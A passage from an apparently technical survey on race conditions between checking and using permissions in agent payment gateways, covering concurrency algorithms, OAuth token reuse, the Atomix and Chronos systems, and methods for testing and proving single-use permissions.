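The checks themselves take little time. Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate with a simpler program that used the same reservations and atomic writes. CommitGate's first check took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer. That difference excludes the time needed to issue the reservation, send it and save it to disk, because both programs had to do this. The whole process, from the first check to the completed change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Putting the approval and ticket services on separate cloud machines accounted for 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds of the longer times. The total is small compared with the seconds that a model takes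 to choose an action.

A short-lived reservation limits how long a withdrawn approval can still be used, but it may expire before the client can use it. When sixteen workers shared one client program, almost none of their 100-millisecond reservations led to a completed change, even though each worker had its own target. The median delay within the client was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process reduced the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of the changes then succeeded. An agent should therefore finish its reasoning before it requests a reservation.

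A longer lifetime doesn't help when many agents want to change the same record. In bursts of sixteen simultaneous requests for one target, exactly one (6.25%) succeeded each time, because the first change moved the record to a new version and the other fifteen reservations were still for the old one. This is the right result for sixteen copies of one payment, but it is wasteful for sixteen separate, approved comments on a ticket. If the refused agents obtained new approvals and tried again together, one would succeed in each round, and the sixteen comments would take 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 attempts.

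Changes unrelated to an action can also block it. Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so changes to a field the agent hadn't read caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other four models.

Narrower conditions avoid this. In another set of tests, when a single counter covered the whole service, the service refused all nine authorized changes that followed an unrelated edit. When the conditions covered only the facts relevant to each change, the service allowed all nine and still refused the six unauthorized ones. But someone has to decide which facts are relevant. If the policy for the $500 payment covers the invoice's amount but not its status, the atomic check will pass even after the supplier has cancelled the invoice.

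## Checking again after the permission has been used

A program can check a permission again after consuming it. If it does so before the payment, it can still withhold the money, but after the payment it can only report a duplicate.

A second look before the payment is tempting when the store offers separate reads and writes but no compare-and-swap. Suppose that each request consumes the permission by writing its own name into a "user" field, and then rereads the field to see whether the name is still there:

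```
pay(permission_id, payee, amount, my_name):
    if store.read(permission_id).user is not empty:      # check
        return "refused"
    store.write(permission_id, user = my_name)           # consume
    if store.read(permission_id).user is not my_name:    # reread
        return "refused"
    bank.transfer(payee, amount)                         # act
    return "paid"
```

The reread catches some races, but not this one:

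| Step | Request A | Request B | User field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks and finds no name | | empty |
| 2 | | checks and finds no name | empty |
| 3 | writes "A" | | A |
| 4 | rereads "A" and pays $500 | | A |
| 5 | | writes "B" | B |
| 6 | | rereads "B" and pays $500 | B |

Both rereads succeed because each happens immediately after its own request's write. Lamport (1987) points out in *A Fast Mutual Exclusion Algorithm* that a process may get no new information by reading back what it has just written.

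Once both requests have passed the check, their writes and rereads can occur in six orders. In four of them, both writes come before both rereads, so only the request that wrote last pays. In the other two, one request writes and rereads before the other writes, so both pay. The reread can therefore fail to prevent a double payment when one request is slow between its check and its write.

### A list that only grows

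The result changes if requests can't overwrite each other. Suppose the permission has a list of users, and the store only adds names to it. Each request appends its name, rereads the list and pays only if no other name is there. In the order above, A finds only its own name and pays, while B finds both names and doesn't pay.

At most one request can ever pay. If both A and B did, each must have reread the list before the other's name was on it. Since each request appends before it rereads, the steps would have to occur in this order:

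append(A) < reread(A) < append(B) < reread(B) < append(A)

That is impossible, because A's append would have to come before itself. The argument holds only if the list is linearizable, because rereading an outdated copy could still let both through.

However, if A and B each append their names before either rereads, both will find two names and stop without paying the supplier. A request that has stopped without paying can safely remove its name and try again after a random delay, but the name of a request that has paid must stay.

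If the store also fixes the order of the names, the first request on the list can pay and all the others refuse. This avoids the double refusal, but only because the append now picks the winner atomically, much as an insert with a unique constraint does.

The list is also more useful than the field when the reread comes after the payment:

| | One field that requests overwrite | A list that only grows |
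|---|---|---|
| Reread before paying | both may pay | at most one pays, and possibly neither |
| Reread after paying | both may pay, and neither may notice | both may pay, but at least one finds both names |

If both requests pay before rereading, the one that appended second will always find the other's name unless it crashes first, but the supplier will already have $1,000.

### Fischer's algorithm

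A single field can work if each request waits before rereading it. Lamport credits this method to Michael Fischer and presents it as perhaps the simplest mutual exclusion algorithm. A process waits until the field is empty, writes its name, pauses and rereads the field. If its name is still there, it enters the protected code and empties the field when it leaves. Otherwise it starts again. For a single-use permission, the name would stay in the field permanently.

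The pause has to outlast any rival's delay. Let *d*₁ be the longest time that a request can take from its check to the end of its write, and *d*₂ the shortest pause between a write and the reread. *A Simplification of a Real-Time Verification Problem* (2010) gives the condition for safety as

*d*₁ < *d*₂

To see why, suppose that A writes its name at time *t*. No request can pass the check after that, because the field is no longer empty. Any other request that might still write has already passed its check, so it must finish writing by *t* + *d*₁. A rereads the field no earlier than *t* + *d*₂, when no more writes can arrive. The field then holds its final value, and only the request whose name it contains can pay.

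With a limit of 50 milliseconds and a pause of 60, the algorithm works if B keeps to the limit and fails if B stalls:

| Time | B keeps to the limit | B stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A passes the check | A passes the check |
| 1 ms | B passes the check | B passes the check |
| 5 ms | A writes "A" | A writes "A" |
| 40 ms | B writes "B" | |
| 65 ms | A rereads "B" and refuses | A rereads "A" and pays |
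| 70 ms | | B writes "B" |
| 100 ms | B rereads "B" and pays | |
| 130 ms | | B rereads "B" and pays |

*Delayed Constraints in Narrowing for the Logic-Based Analyses of Real-Time Systems* (2026) does not fix either time limit and finds that two processes are then enough to violate mutual exclusion. An attacker may also interfere with the timing. According to *Parametric non-interference in timed automata* (2020), a fast enough intruder can get two processes into the protected code at once.

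Lamport thought that assumptions about speed might be acceptable for a low-level routine that nothing can interrupt. They are much harder to justify for an agent's gateway, because pauses and network delays can outlast any reasonable wait, just as they can outlast a lease. Lamport also objected that every process has to wait for the worst case, even when no other process is competing. One of his algorithms uses only reads and writes, needs no time limit, and takes seven memory accesses when there is no competition.

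### A permission withdrawn and granted again

Rereading can also miss a change to the permission itself. In this example, the agent checks only whether the manager's approval is in force:

| Time | Event | Status | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent checks the approval | granted | 3 |
| 10:02 | The manager learns that the supplier has a new bank account and withdraws the approval | withdrawn | 4 |
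| 10:03 | The manager approves a payment to the new account | granted | 5 |
| 10:04 | The agent rereads the status and pays the old account | granted | 5 |

If a permission is revoked and then granted again between the two checks, the agent finds "granted" both times and wrongly concludes that nothing has happened in between. Programmers call this the ABA problem, because a value goes from A to B and back to A.

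A version number that increases with every change lets the agent detect that a permission was withdrawn and restored between its two checks. The agent notes version 3 at the first check, finds version 5 at the second and stops. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the version of the grant that authorized each operation, which makes this comparison possible. The agent may sometimes stop unnecessarily, for instance if a manager withdrew the approval by mistake and restored it unchanged. It can then check the request against the new version.

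The version number must never decrease. If someone deletes the record and recreates it at version 1, or restores it from an old backup, a later version can have the same number as an earlier one. A fingerprint of the approval's contents has the same weakness, because identical contents produce the same fingerprint.

### Why a check at the end can work

Optimistic concurrency control also leaves its check until the end, yet it is safe. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, divide a transaction into three phases:

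1. In the read phase, the transaction reads whatever it needs but makes its changes only on private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the database checks whether other transactions have changed anything that this one read.
3. In the write phase, which happens only if validation succeeds, the private copies become public.

Suppose the database has completed seven transactions when A and B start. Both read "unused" and write "used" on private copies. A finishes first. No other transaction has completed since A started, so A's copy becomes public and A becomes transaction 8. When B finishes, the database finds that transaction 8 wrote to a record that B had read. It discards B's copy and restarts B, which now reads "used" and refuses.

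B's mistake did no harm because nobody else had seen its copy. In the simplest version of the method, validation and writing also share one critical section, a stretch of code that only one transaction can run at a time. As with an atomic check at commit, no change can happen between the two steps. The ABA problem doesn't arise either, because the database checks which records other transactions have written rather than their values.

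Kung and Robinson also count returning the result of a query as a write, so it has to wait for validation. By that standard, a program can't send a payment during the read phase. If A and B both did, validation would discard B's changes to the database, but the supplier would still have the second $500.

The method suits short transactions that seldom conflict. The database can keep only a limited history of changes, so a transaction that runs longer than that history covers fails validation and has to start again. If a transaction fails repeatedly, Kung and Robinson suggest rerunning it one last time while holding the critical section throughout, which blocks every other write to the database.

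### Atomix holds back tool effects

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, extend this idea from database records to agents' tools. Atomix is software that sits between the agents and the tools, and it groups related tool calls into a transaction:

1. The agent makes its calls. A small adapter for each tool records what the call reads and what it may change.
2. When all the calls have finished, the software that coordinates the agents seals the transaction, so nobody can add to it.
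3. The transaction waits until earlier ones that involve the same resources have finished. If one of them has changed something that it read, it aborts.
4. Otherwise it commits, and Atomix releases the effects that it has held back.

To decide when the wait is over, Atomix gives each transaction a number *e* and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource *r*. The marker reaches *e* only when every transaction with a lower number that touches *r* has finished. The transaction may commit when

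frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it read or may change

Atomix prevents a permission from being used twice if the adapters list the permission record as a resource. It holds request B's payment until request A has finished. B's reading of "unused" is then out of date, so Atomix aborts B and never sends its payment.

Atomix doesn't treat every effect alike:

| Kind of effect | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the transaction aborts |
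|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait | a change to data in memory | Atomix holds it back | Atomix discards it |
| Can be undone | a hotel reservation | it happens immediately | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Can't be undone | an email or a bank transfer | Atomix holds it back | Atomix never sends it |

The hotel reservation happens immediately, so the agent receives the hotel's real confirmation and other people can see the booking before the transaction commits. An email is queued instead, and the agent receives only a message saying so. An effect is hard to hold back if the agent needs its actual result for the next step, such as the bank's reference number for a payment. A question to an outside service poses a similar problem, because sending it discloses its contents.

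Atomix also can't release two irreversible effects as a single unit. If a transaction contains a payment and an email, the payment may go out and the email may then fail permanently. Only the bank and the mail service could prevent this, by offering a way to prepare both actions and confirm them together.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with four agents that tried to cancel or change the same shop order. Each agent used GPT-4o-mini between reading and writing. Without protection, the agents made three conflicting changes per run. Locking each call separately made no difference, because the locks didn't cover the time between calls. Atomix prevented all conflicts, as did a method that checked again before writing and retried if anything had changed. That method rejected three writes per run.

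These results depend on correct adapters. When the researchers deliberately labeled some tools with the wrong kind of effect, 17 of 200 irreversible effects got out. When the adapters listed too few resources, 66 of 200 runs broke a rule.

Holding back a payment doesn't by itself confirm that it is still permitted. Developers can add their own check just before the commit, but if the approval is stored in another system, it can still change between the check and the commit.

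### Undoing an effect

When a duplicate has already happened, the program can try to reverse it. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this, called a saga. A saga splits a long transaction into steps that take effect one by one, each with a compensating step that undoes it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the earlier ones. A refund could compensate for a payment, and a cancellation for a booking.

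Mohammadi and colleagues compared this approach with holding effects back. They ran 500 trials in which a workflow should have stopped without sending an email, 100 for each of five causes, such as a failed tool or an outdated reading:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Saga | 400 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 of 500 |
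| Restart from a saved checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Two other methods that held the email back | 0 of 500 |

The saga failed for four of the five causes because the email had already gone out and no later step could recall it. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases, so Atomix did not succeed by blocking everything. The percentages depend on which failures the researchers chose, and the researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods. The two other methods that held emails back were just as safe, but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

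Refunds can have races too. Suppose A and B both pay, reread the growing list and find two names. If each then requests a $500 refund, the supplier returns the whole $1,000 and the invoice is unpaid again. The refund therefore needs its own permission, which only one request can consume.

If nothing can reverse the effect, the program can still raise an alarm and block further use of the permission. This may prevent a third payment, though it doesn't recover the second $500.

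### OAuth's response to reuse

OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access to people's accounts, has an automatic response to late detection. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth for authorization. When a person agrees to give a program access, an authorization server issues a code, in effect a single-use permission, which the program exchanges for an access token.

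*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the next version of OAuth, requires the server to issue an access token only once for each authorization code. If a second valid request arrives with the same code, the server must refuse it and should revoke the tokens it issued the first time. If the first request came from a thief, revoking the tokens ends the thief's access but doesn't undo anything the thief has already done.

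The second request has to be valid in every other respect before the server revokes anything. Otherwise, someone who had stolen the code but not its matching secret could lock out the real program by sending a faulty request.

Many programs also receive a refresh token, which they use to obtain new access tokens without asking the person again. Under a scheme called rotation, each use of a refresh token replaces it with a new one. If the old one appears again, the server concludes that someone may have stolen it. But two honest workers that share a token can produce the same sequence:

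| Step | Theft | Two honest workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The thief presents token 1 and receives token 2 | Worker 1 presents token 1 and receives token 2 |
| 2 | The real program presents token 1 | Worker 2 presents token 1 |
| 3 | The server revokes token 2 | The server revokes token 2 |

*OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Lodderstedt, 2025), the current security guidance, says the server can't tell which party sent the old token. The server therefore revokes the active token, and the real program has to get a new authorization. An agent working overnight might have to stop until someone wakes up and approves its access again.

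A lost reply can also cause a false alarm, since the program never receives token 2 and tries token 1 again. In *Authorization code reuse and OAuth 2.1*, an email discussion of the rule for codes, Annabelle Richard Backman (2021) listed other innocent causes, such as servers that crash partway through a request and people who refresh their browsers. She favoured letting a client retry with the same code if it could still prove its identity. Mike Jones wanted to keep reuse forbidden for clients, but suggested relaxing the server's duty to refuse it because one-time use was hard to enforce across many machines. The 2026 draft still requires servers to refuse reused codes.

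Developers can avoid some false alarms by letting only one worker refresh the token and share the result. A server can also accept the old token for a short grace period, but a thief could use it during that period.

Software differs in how far it follows the recommendation to revoke. Django OAuth Toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* explains that the library rotates refresh tokens by default, but revokes all related tokens after reuse only if the developer turns on another setting. In *query over certification test for access tokens being revoked*, Heenan describes a test that requires servers to reject a reused code, but only gives a warning if the token issued for the code's first use still works. Challenger, a service that verifies people's contact addresses, only began limiting codes to one use with a change in July 2026, which Grothoff (2026) records in *Abite by RFC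 6749 4.1.2*.

Reuse detection doesn't replace atomic consumption. If two requests with the same code both pass the check, the server issues two tokens and detects no reuse.

### Usage control

Some effects last long enough for a system to check the permission while they are happening. In the early 2000s, Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu developed a model for this called usage control (UCON). In ordinary access control, a system decides once, before access begins, but under UCON it can also keep checking during use and end the access if the conditions no longer hold. The system can update its records before, during or after use, for example by marking a single-use permission as used before access begins or counting down a budget while a job runs.

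Checking again during use suits an agent that rents a server by the hour or sends a long series of emails. If someone withdraws the permission halfway through, the next check can stop the rest. If the agent sends *r* emails per second and the system checks every Δ seconds, up to about *r*Δ emails can go out after the withdrawal. At five emails per second and a check every ten seconds, that is up to about 50 emails. Checking before each email would reduce the number, but would leave the usual gap between checking the permission and sending the email.

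A single bank transfer offers much less opportunity for such checks.

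## How these races are tested

A test for double consumption must count effects at the service that applies them, because the agent's report and the permission record can both look normal after a double payment.

Tests that look for error messages or extra database writes can also miss a race. *RACEDB*, by Chen, Kwon and Lee, gives an example from the shop software Zen Cart. A customer with $100 of store credit sends $50 to each of two accounts at the same moment. Both requests read a balance of $100 and write back $50, so the customer has given away $100 and still has $50. Two existing tools missed the fault, one because no error message appeared and the other because the database performed no more writes than it would for two separate requests.

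RaceDB runs the same requests one at a time and then together, and checks, among other things, whether the resulting data differ. It found 39 harmful races in 14 web applications, compared with 18 and 17 for the two older tools. The older tools found nothing that RaceDB missed, but the comparison can't reveal races that all three missed.

The counter should also be independent of the system under test. To check AID-Guard, Tong and colleagues wrote a separate recorder that shared no code with it and couldn't read its permission database. The recorder counted one effect in each of four scenarios and none in the other three, as expected.

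### A small test for a single-use permission

The basic test starts several workers, holds them at a barrier until all are ready, and releases them together to use one permission:

```
def test_single_use(n):
    bank = FakeBank()                      # keeps its own list of payments
    gateway = Gateway(store, bank)
    permission = store.create("supplier", 500)
    barrier = Barrier(n)

    def worker():
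        barrier.wait()                     # continue only when all n are here
        return gateway.pay(permission, "supplier", 500)

    results = run_in_parallel(worker, n)

    assert results.count("paid") == 1      # one admission
    assert len(bank.payments) == 1         # one effect
```

The two assertions detect different faults. If the gateway admits two requests but the bank recognises the second as a repeat, only the first assertion fails. If the gateway admits one request and the adapter sends it twice, only the second fails. Both assertions require a count of exactly one, because a gateway that refused every request would pass a test for "at most one".

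The test setup can easily hide the race. If the program switches tasks only when one of them waits, and the fake bank answers instantly, each worker finishes without interruption. The fake bank should therefore delay its answers. If the company runs several copies of its gateway, the workers should use different copies, because a lock in one copy's memory would pass a test that used only that copy.

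Another useful check is to remove the protection and see whether the test fails. When Tong and colleagues removed AID-Guard's single-use rule, the provider's own duplicate detection still prevented extra effects. They point out that this doesn't make the rule unnecessary. A test of the permission store needs a fake bank that accepts every order, so that no other safeguard can hide a failure.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* tests eight simultaneous requests for each of 282 actions. Neither CapLease nor the equivalent server-side ledger allowed a double use.

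### Why repetition misses races

If a bad order occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1%, it takes about 300 runs to reach a 95% chance. For *p* = 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.

A tester seldom knows *p* beforehand, and it can vary between similar machines. In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) repeated an attack on crun, a program that sets up containers (isolated environments for software). The attack's success rate ranged from 0.10% to 1.6% on identical virtual machines. About 190 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success at the higher rate, but only about a 17% chance at the lower rate.

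The same formula gives an upper bound on *p* after a series of clean runs. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

The tests of CapLease and the server-side ledger included 28,200 races between withdrawing a permission and starting to use it, and none broke the rules. These were not races between two requests to spend the same permission. The total comes from 282 actions, 50 repeats and two designs, and the bound depends on which of these count as independent:

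| Independent trials | *n* | 95% upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Every race | 28,200 | 0.011% |
| Every race of one design | 14,100 | 0.021% |
| Every action | 282 | 1.1% |

The lowest bound is probably too optimistic. The 50 repeats ran the same action through the same code, and the two designs used the same database transitions. If the test's timing never produced a certain order of operations, repeating the test wouldn't help find a race that depends on that order. Even a correct bound applies only to the test conditions, so it may not hold under a heavier load or against an attacker who can slow the program down.

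### Pausing a request at the worst moment

A more reliable test forces the bad order:

1. Start request A and pause it after it has read "unused" but before it consumes the permission.
2. Run request B to the end.
3. Let A continue.
4. Count the payments at the bank.

The original program pays twice every time. With compare-and-swap, A's swap fails and the bank receives one payment. Replacing request B with a manager's withdrawal of permission turns this into a test for stale permissions.

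The pause should end when B has finished, not after a fixed time. In one of Naeem and Henry's tests, the competing change took a median of 0.70 milliseconds and at most 0.94. Pauses of up to 0.1 milliseconds never exposed the fault in 200 trials each, while pauses of 1 millisecond or more exposed it every time. On a slower machine, 1 millisecond might not have been enough.

This test can hang if A holds a lock that B needs. B should wait in that case, so the test needs a time limit. When the limit expires, the test releases A and confirms that B is refused.

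### Chronos and the evidence for a fix

Chronos, a system by Naeem and Henry, forces pauses mainly in unmodified programs on standard Linux. It stops a program just before a chosen request to the operating system. A separate process then makes the attacker's change, using only the rights a real attacker would have. Chronos resumes the program once the change is complete.

One test used an old flaw in runc, another program that sets up containers. Runc checked a directory and then attached files there, but an attacker could replace the directory with a link between those two steps and expose the host machine's files. The median window was at most 28 microseconds. Without a pause, the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 attempts. With Chronos, the swap redirected the vulnerable version of runc in all 100 runs, while the fixed version still used the original directory in all 50 runs.

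A clean result is weak evidence of a fix, as the 1,397 failed attempts show. In 712 of them the attack lost the race, and in the other 685 the vulnerable version refused the altered path, much as a fixed version might. Chronos therefore labels a version "fixed" only with positive evidence, such as proof that the program used the original directory even though the swap had finished. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the result is "indeterminate". In tests of other ways to pause the program, two simpler checkers, which looked only at the effect, each labelled the vulnerable version "fixed" in 800 trials where the swap had come too late, while Chronos never did.

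Reliable labels also make it easier to find the change that fixed a race. The usual method, bisection, tests a version in the middle of the history and discards half of the remaining versions each time, so one wrong label sends the search the wrong way. Naeem and Henry compared Chronos with two statistical methods that repeat the ordinary attack:

| Race | Success rate without a pause | Median attempts, statistical methods | Trials with Chronos |
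|---|---|---|---|
| runc, swapped directory | 21.5% | 36 and 165 | 6 |
| runc, hidden device file | 4.0% | 475 and 398 | 7 |
| crun, swapped directory | 0.10% | 27,350 and 40,000 | 16 |

In the last row, the statistical methods found the right change in only 1 of 10 searches. The gap is smaller when attacks succeed more often. With 19 simultaneous victims, the first attack succeeded 94% of the time, and the statistical methods needed medians of 8 and 12 attempts.

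Chronos found the expected change in all 27 of its searches. It also helped uncover incomplete fixes in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate, and in the software installer rpm, along with a Debian package of rpm that Debian's security tracker wrongly listed as fixed. Without a pause, the chrony attack had succeeded once in 1,200 runs.

Someone has to describe the race before Chronos can test it. If a later version fixes the step described but reintroduces the fault through another step, Chronos may label it fixed. A forced pause also shows only that a harmful ordering is possible, not how often it would occur. The cases came from containers and system software, but a permission gateway has a similar place to pause, just before it contacts the bank.

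### Thirty races with the same winner

A tester can't pause an outside service such as Stripe between its internal steps and can only control when requests arrive. Tong and colleagues created 30 test payments and, for each one, used a barrier to release a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The two requests overlapped in all 30 trials, and the cancellation won every time.

If both requests had been equally likely to win, the chance of the same one winning all 30 trials would have been 2 × 0.5³⁰, or about 1 in 537 million. Something in the timing must have favoured cancellation. The trials support the claim that a cancelled payment stays cancelled, but they did not test what happens when a confirmation narrowly beats a cancellation.

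Tong and colleagues tested successful confirmations separately, and they caution that the trials don't prove Stripe linearizable. A stronger test would delay the cancellation by increasing amounts until the confirmation started to win, then run many trials near that delay. It should record which request won each trial, because the number of overlapping requests doesn't show whether both orders occurred.

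### Checking a recorded history

Counting payments can miss a fault that hasn't yet caused a double payment. In this history, one request uses a permission while two others read its status:

| Operation | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses the permission | 0 ms | 40 ms | granted |
| B reads the status | 10 ms | 20 ms | "used" |
| C reads the status | 25 ms | 50 ms | "unused" |

There is one admission and one effect, so the barrier test's assertions would hold. But the record isn't linearizable. B finished before C started, so B must come before C, which leaves three possible orders:

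- A, B, C: C should have read "used".
- B, A, C: B should have read "unused".
- B, C, A: B should have read "unused".

None of the possible orders gives the recorded results. C probably read an outdated copy, and a program that relied on C's result could pay again. If C had started at 15 milliseconds, the order C, A, B would have been possible and the history would be correct.

A linearizability checker automates this search. It needs the start, end and result of every operation and a simple description of how the record should behave. The number of possible orders grows quickly, and ten operations that all overlap have 10!, or about 3.6 million. Short histories are therefore easier to check, and many short ones are often more useful than a single long one.

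Tong and colleagues checked three histories of AID-Guard, each with two overlapping operations, and found a valid order for each. The checks are useful for specific cases, such as a late delivery that arrives during recovery, but they cover very few of the possible histories.

Rules that involve several records need a different checker. In *Elle*, Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020) use the results that clients received to infer which transactions must have come before others. They choose test data whose contents reveal the order of past changes, such as a list that only grows. If the dependencies form a cycle, no one-at-a-time order could explain the results. In the earlier example with two emergency credits, agent 1 read *y* before agent 2 spent it, and agent 2 read *x* before agent 1 spent it, so each agent would have to come before the other.

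Elle doesn't detect anomalies that depend on a search condition, so it could miss the case where two agents each add up a spending log and insert a new row.

### Crashing the program at every step

Crash injection stops the program at a chosen step, restarts it and counts the effects after recovery. Suppose that the payment program consumes the permission, sends the order with an idempotency key and then saves the outcome:

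| Crash point | Permission record | Payments before recovery | Payments after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consumption | unused | 0 | 1 |
| After consumption, before sending | used, no outcome | 0 | 1 |
| After the bank pays, before saving the outcome | used, no outcome | 1 | 1 |
| After saving the outcome | used, paid | 1 | 1 |

The program can't distinguish the two middle cases, so a test needs both. A recovery routine that never resends would pass the later case and fail the earlier one. A routine that resends with a new key would get the opposite results.

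A test that simulates a crash should kill the whole process, because after an ordinary error the program may run clean-up code, such as releasing a lock, that a real crash would skip.

Tests also need to crash the system before and after each database write commits. Tong and colleagues did this at six points in AID-Guard, including when it saved the provider's result and when it passed a reservation to a replacement request. In all twelve cases, the related changes were either all saved or all lost. CapLease's crash tests found duplicates at a service that ignored idempotency keys, which confirmed that the tests could detect a repeated effect.

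A crash test that sends only one request can miss a race during recovery. The test should send a second request while the first program is down and a third as it restarts.

### Finding races in database logs

Races can also leave evidence in a log from a run in which no requests overlapped. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, developed a method that works from the database commands of ordinary requests:

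1. Record which data each request reads and writes.
2. Link any two operations that touch the same data if at least one of them is a write, and allow for several copies of each request.
3. Look for a path that leaves a request through one operation and returns through another.
4. Discard any result that the database's isolation level would prevent.

In the payment program, request A reads the permission and later writes to it. Request B, a copy of A, makes the same write. One link joins A's read to B's write, and another joins B's write to A's write, so B's write could fall between A's two steps. A log of one successful payment is enough to find this race.

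Warszawski and Bailis applied the method to 12 programs for running online shops, together used by about two million websites. They confirmed 22 vulnerabilities on their own installations. Nine of the programs offered gift vouchers, a form of limited-use permission, and eight of those nine let a customer overspend a voucher.

In 17 of the 22 cases, the program had not put the related steps in one transaction, so a stricter isolation level would not have helped. The shop program Magento locked a row before changing the stock, but it had already checked the stock outside that transaction. Weak default isolation levels caused the other five vulnerabilities.

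The method produced a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations per program. Restricting the search to important data, such as the number of times a voucher had been used, reduced this to 37. Four of the potential vulnerabilities were false alarms, for example because the program had its own lock, which didn't appear in the database log. Confirming an attack took about two hours, and eight of the 22 attacks required adding a 200-millisecond delay between the program and its database.

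Such attacks have caused real losses. Warszawski and Bailis cite the Bitcoin exchange Flexcoin, which closed in 2014 after an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests and overdrew accounts before their balances updated.

RaceDB extends the method by following values through the program's code. This matters if a shop looks up a coupon by its printed code but records its use under an internal number in another table. Nine of the 39 harmful races RaceDB found involved more than one table, and both older tools missed all nine. RaceDB also reported 43 races with no confirmed harm, such as one that makes a visitor count incorrect, and 24 false alarms.

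Log analysis can't find a race in a request that the log doesn't contain. This is a particular problem for agents, because they may delegate work or retry a payment only occasionally. A database log also omits what happens at the bank that processes a payment.

### Trying every order

In systematic schedule exploration, the test controls which request runs next, so it can try one order after another. Naeem and Henry cite CHESS and CONCURRIT as tools that control the schedule this way.

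Testing every possible ordering is practical for small programs. Khan's three child agents each checked the budget, waited for a model's reply and then recorded the cost. The three checks and three recordings can interleave in 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 ways, and a test could try them all in moments by using prepared replies in place of the model.

Larger programs have too many orders to test them all. Two requests with ten steps each have 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756, and three have about 5.6 trillion. One solution is to limit the number of interruptions. If one request may be interrupted once while the other runs to completion, two ten-step requests have only 18 orders, nine that interrupt A and nine that interrupt B. These include the double payment, which only requires B to run between A's check and A's consumption. This method can still miss faults that need more interruptions.

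Model checking explores a simplified description of the system instead of the program itself. The description lists the possible states and the steps between them, and the checker visits every state those steps can reach. For the $500 payment, the permission is either unused or used, and each of the two requests is waiting, past its check, paid or refused, which gives 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations. If checking and paying are separate steps, the requests can reach 11 of these combinations, including one in which both have paid. If checking and consuming the permission are one step, they can reach only five, none of which includes two payments.

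Tong and colleagues explored two larger models. One covered how AID-Guard creates and claims a permission and had 199 states within six steps. The other covered payment and recovery and had 312 states within eight steps. They found no forbidden state in either. Each model followed only one permission, so the results don't cover several competing permissions or longer sequences.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

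A proof can cover any number of requests and runs of any length, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the assumptions. The proof applies to the mathematical model, and it covers the running code only if someone also proves that the code behaves like the model.

CommitGate's Lean proofs assume that every effect passes through a service that checks and applies it atomically. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* excludes effects that bypass this service, facts the policy omits, and approval services that sign false statements. If a programmer implemented the atomic step as a read followed by a write, the proofs would still be correct, but the service would contain the race between checking and using a permission.

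Tests are therefore still needed to check that the code matches the model's assumptions. A tester can force a pause to check whether a supposedly atomic step really is atomic, and can search for other code with the bank's credentials that might bypass the gateway.

| Method | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier test | double consumption when the window is wide | narrow windows and orders that the timing never produces |
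| Forced pause | double consumption or a stale permission at the chosen point | races at other points |
| Linearizability check | impossible results in a recorded history, including outdated reads | faults that the run didn't trigger and effects outside the record |
| Crash injection | lost or repeated effects after a restart | races between live requests, unless the test includes them |
| Database log analysis | unprotected reads and writes, even in a run without overlap | requests missing from the log and effects outside the database |
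| Schedule exploration | harmful orders within the chosen limits | orders beyond those limits and steps at outside services |
| Model checking | design faults within the size of the model | larger cases and code that differs from the model |
| Machine-checked proof | design faults that prevent the proof from going through | false assumptions and code that differs from the model |
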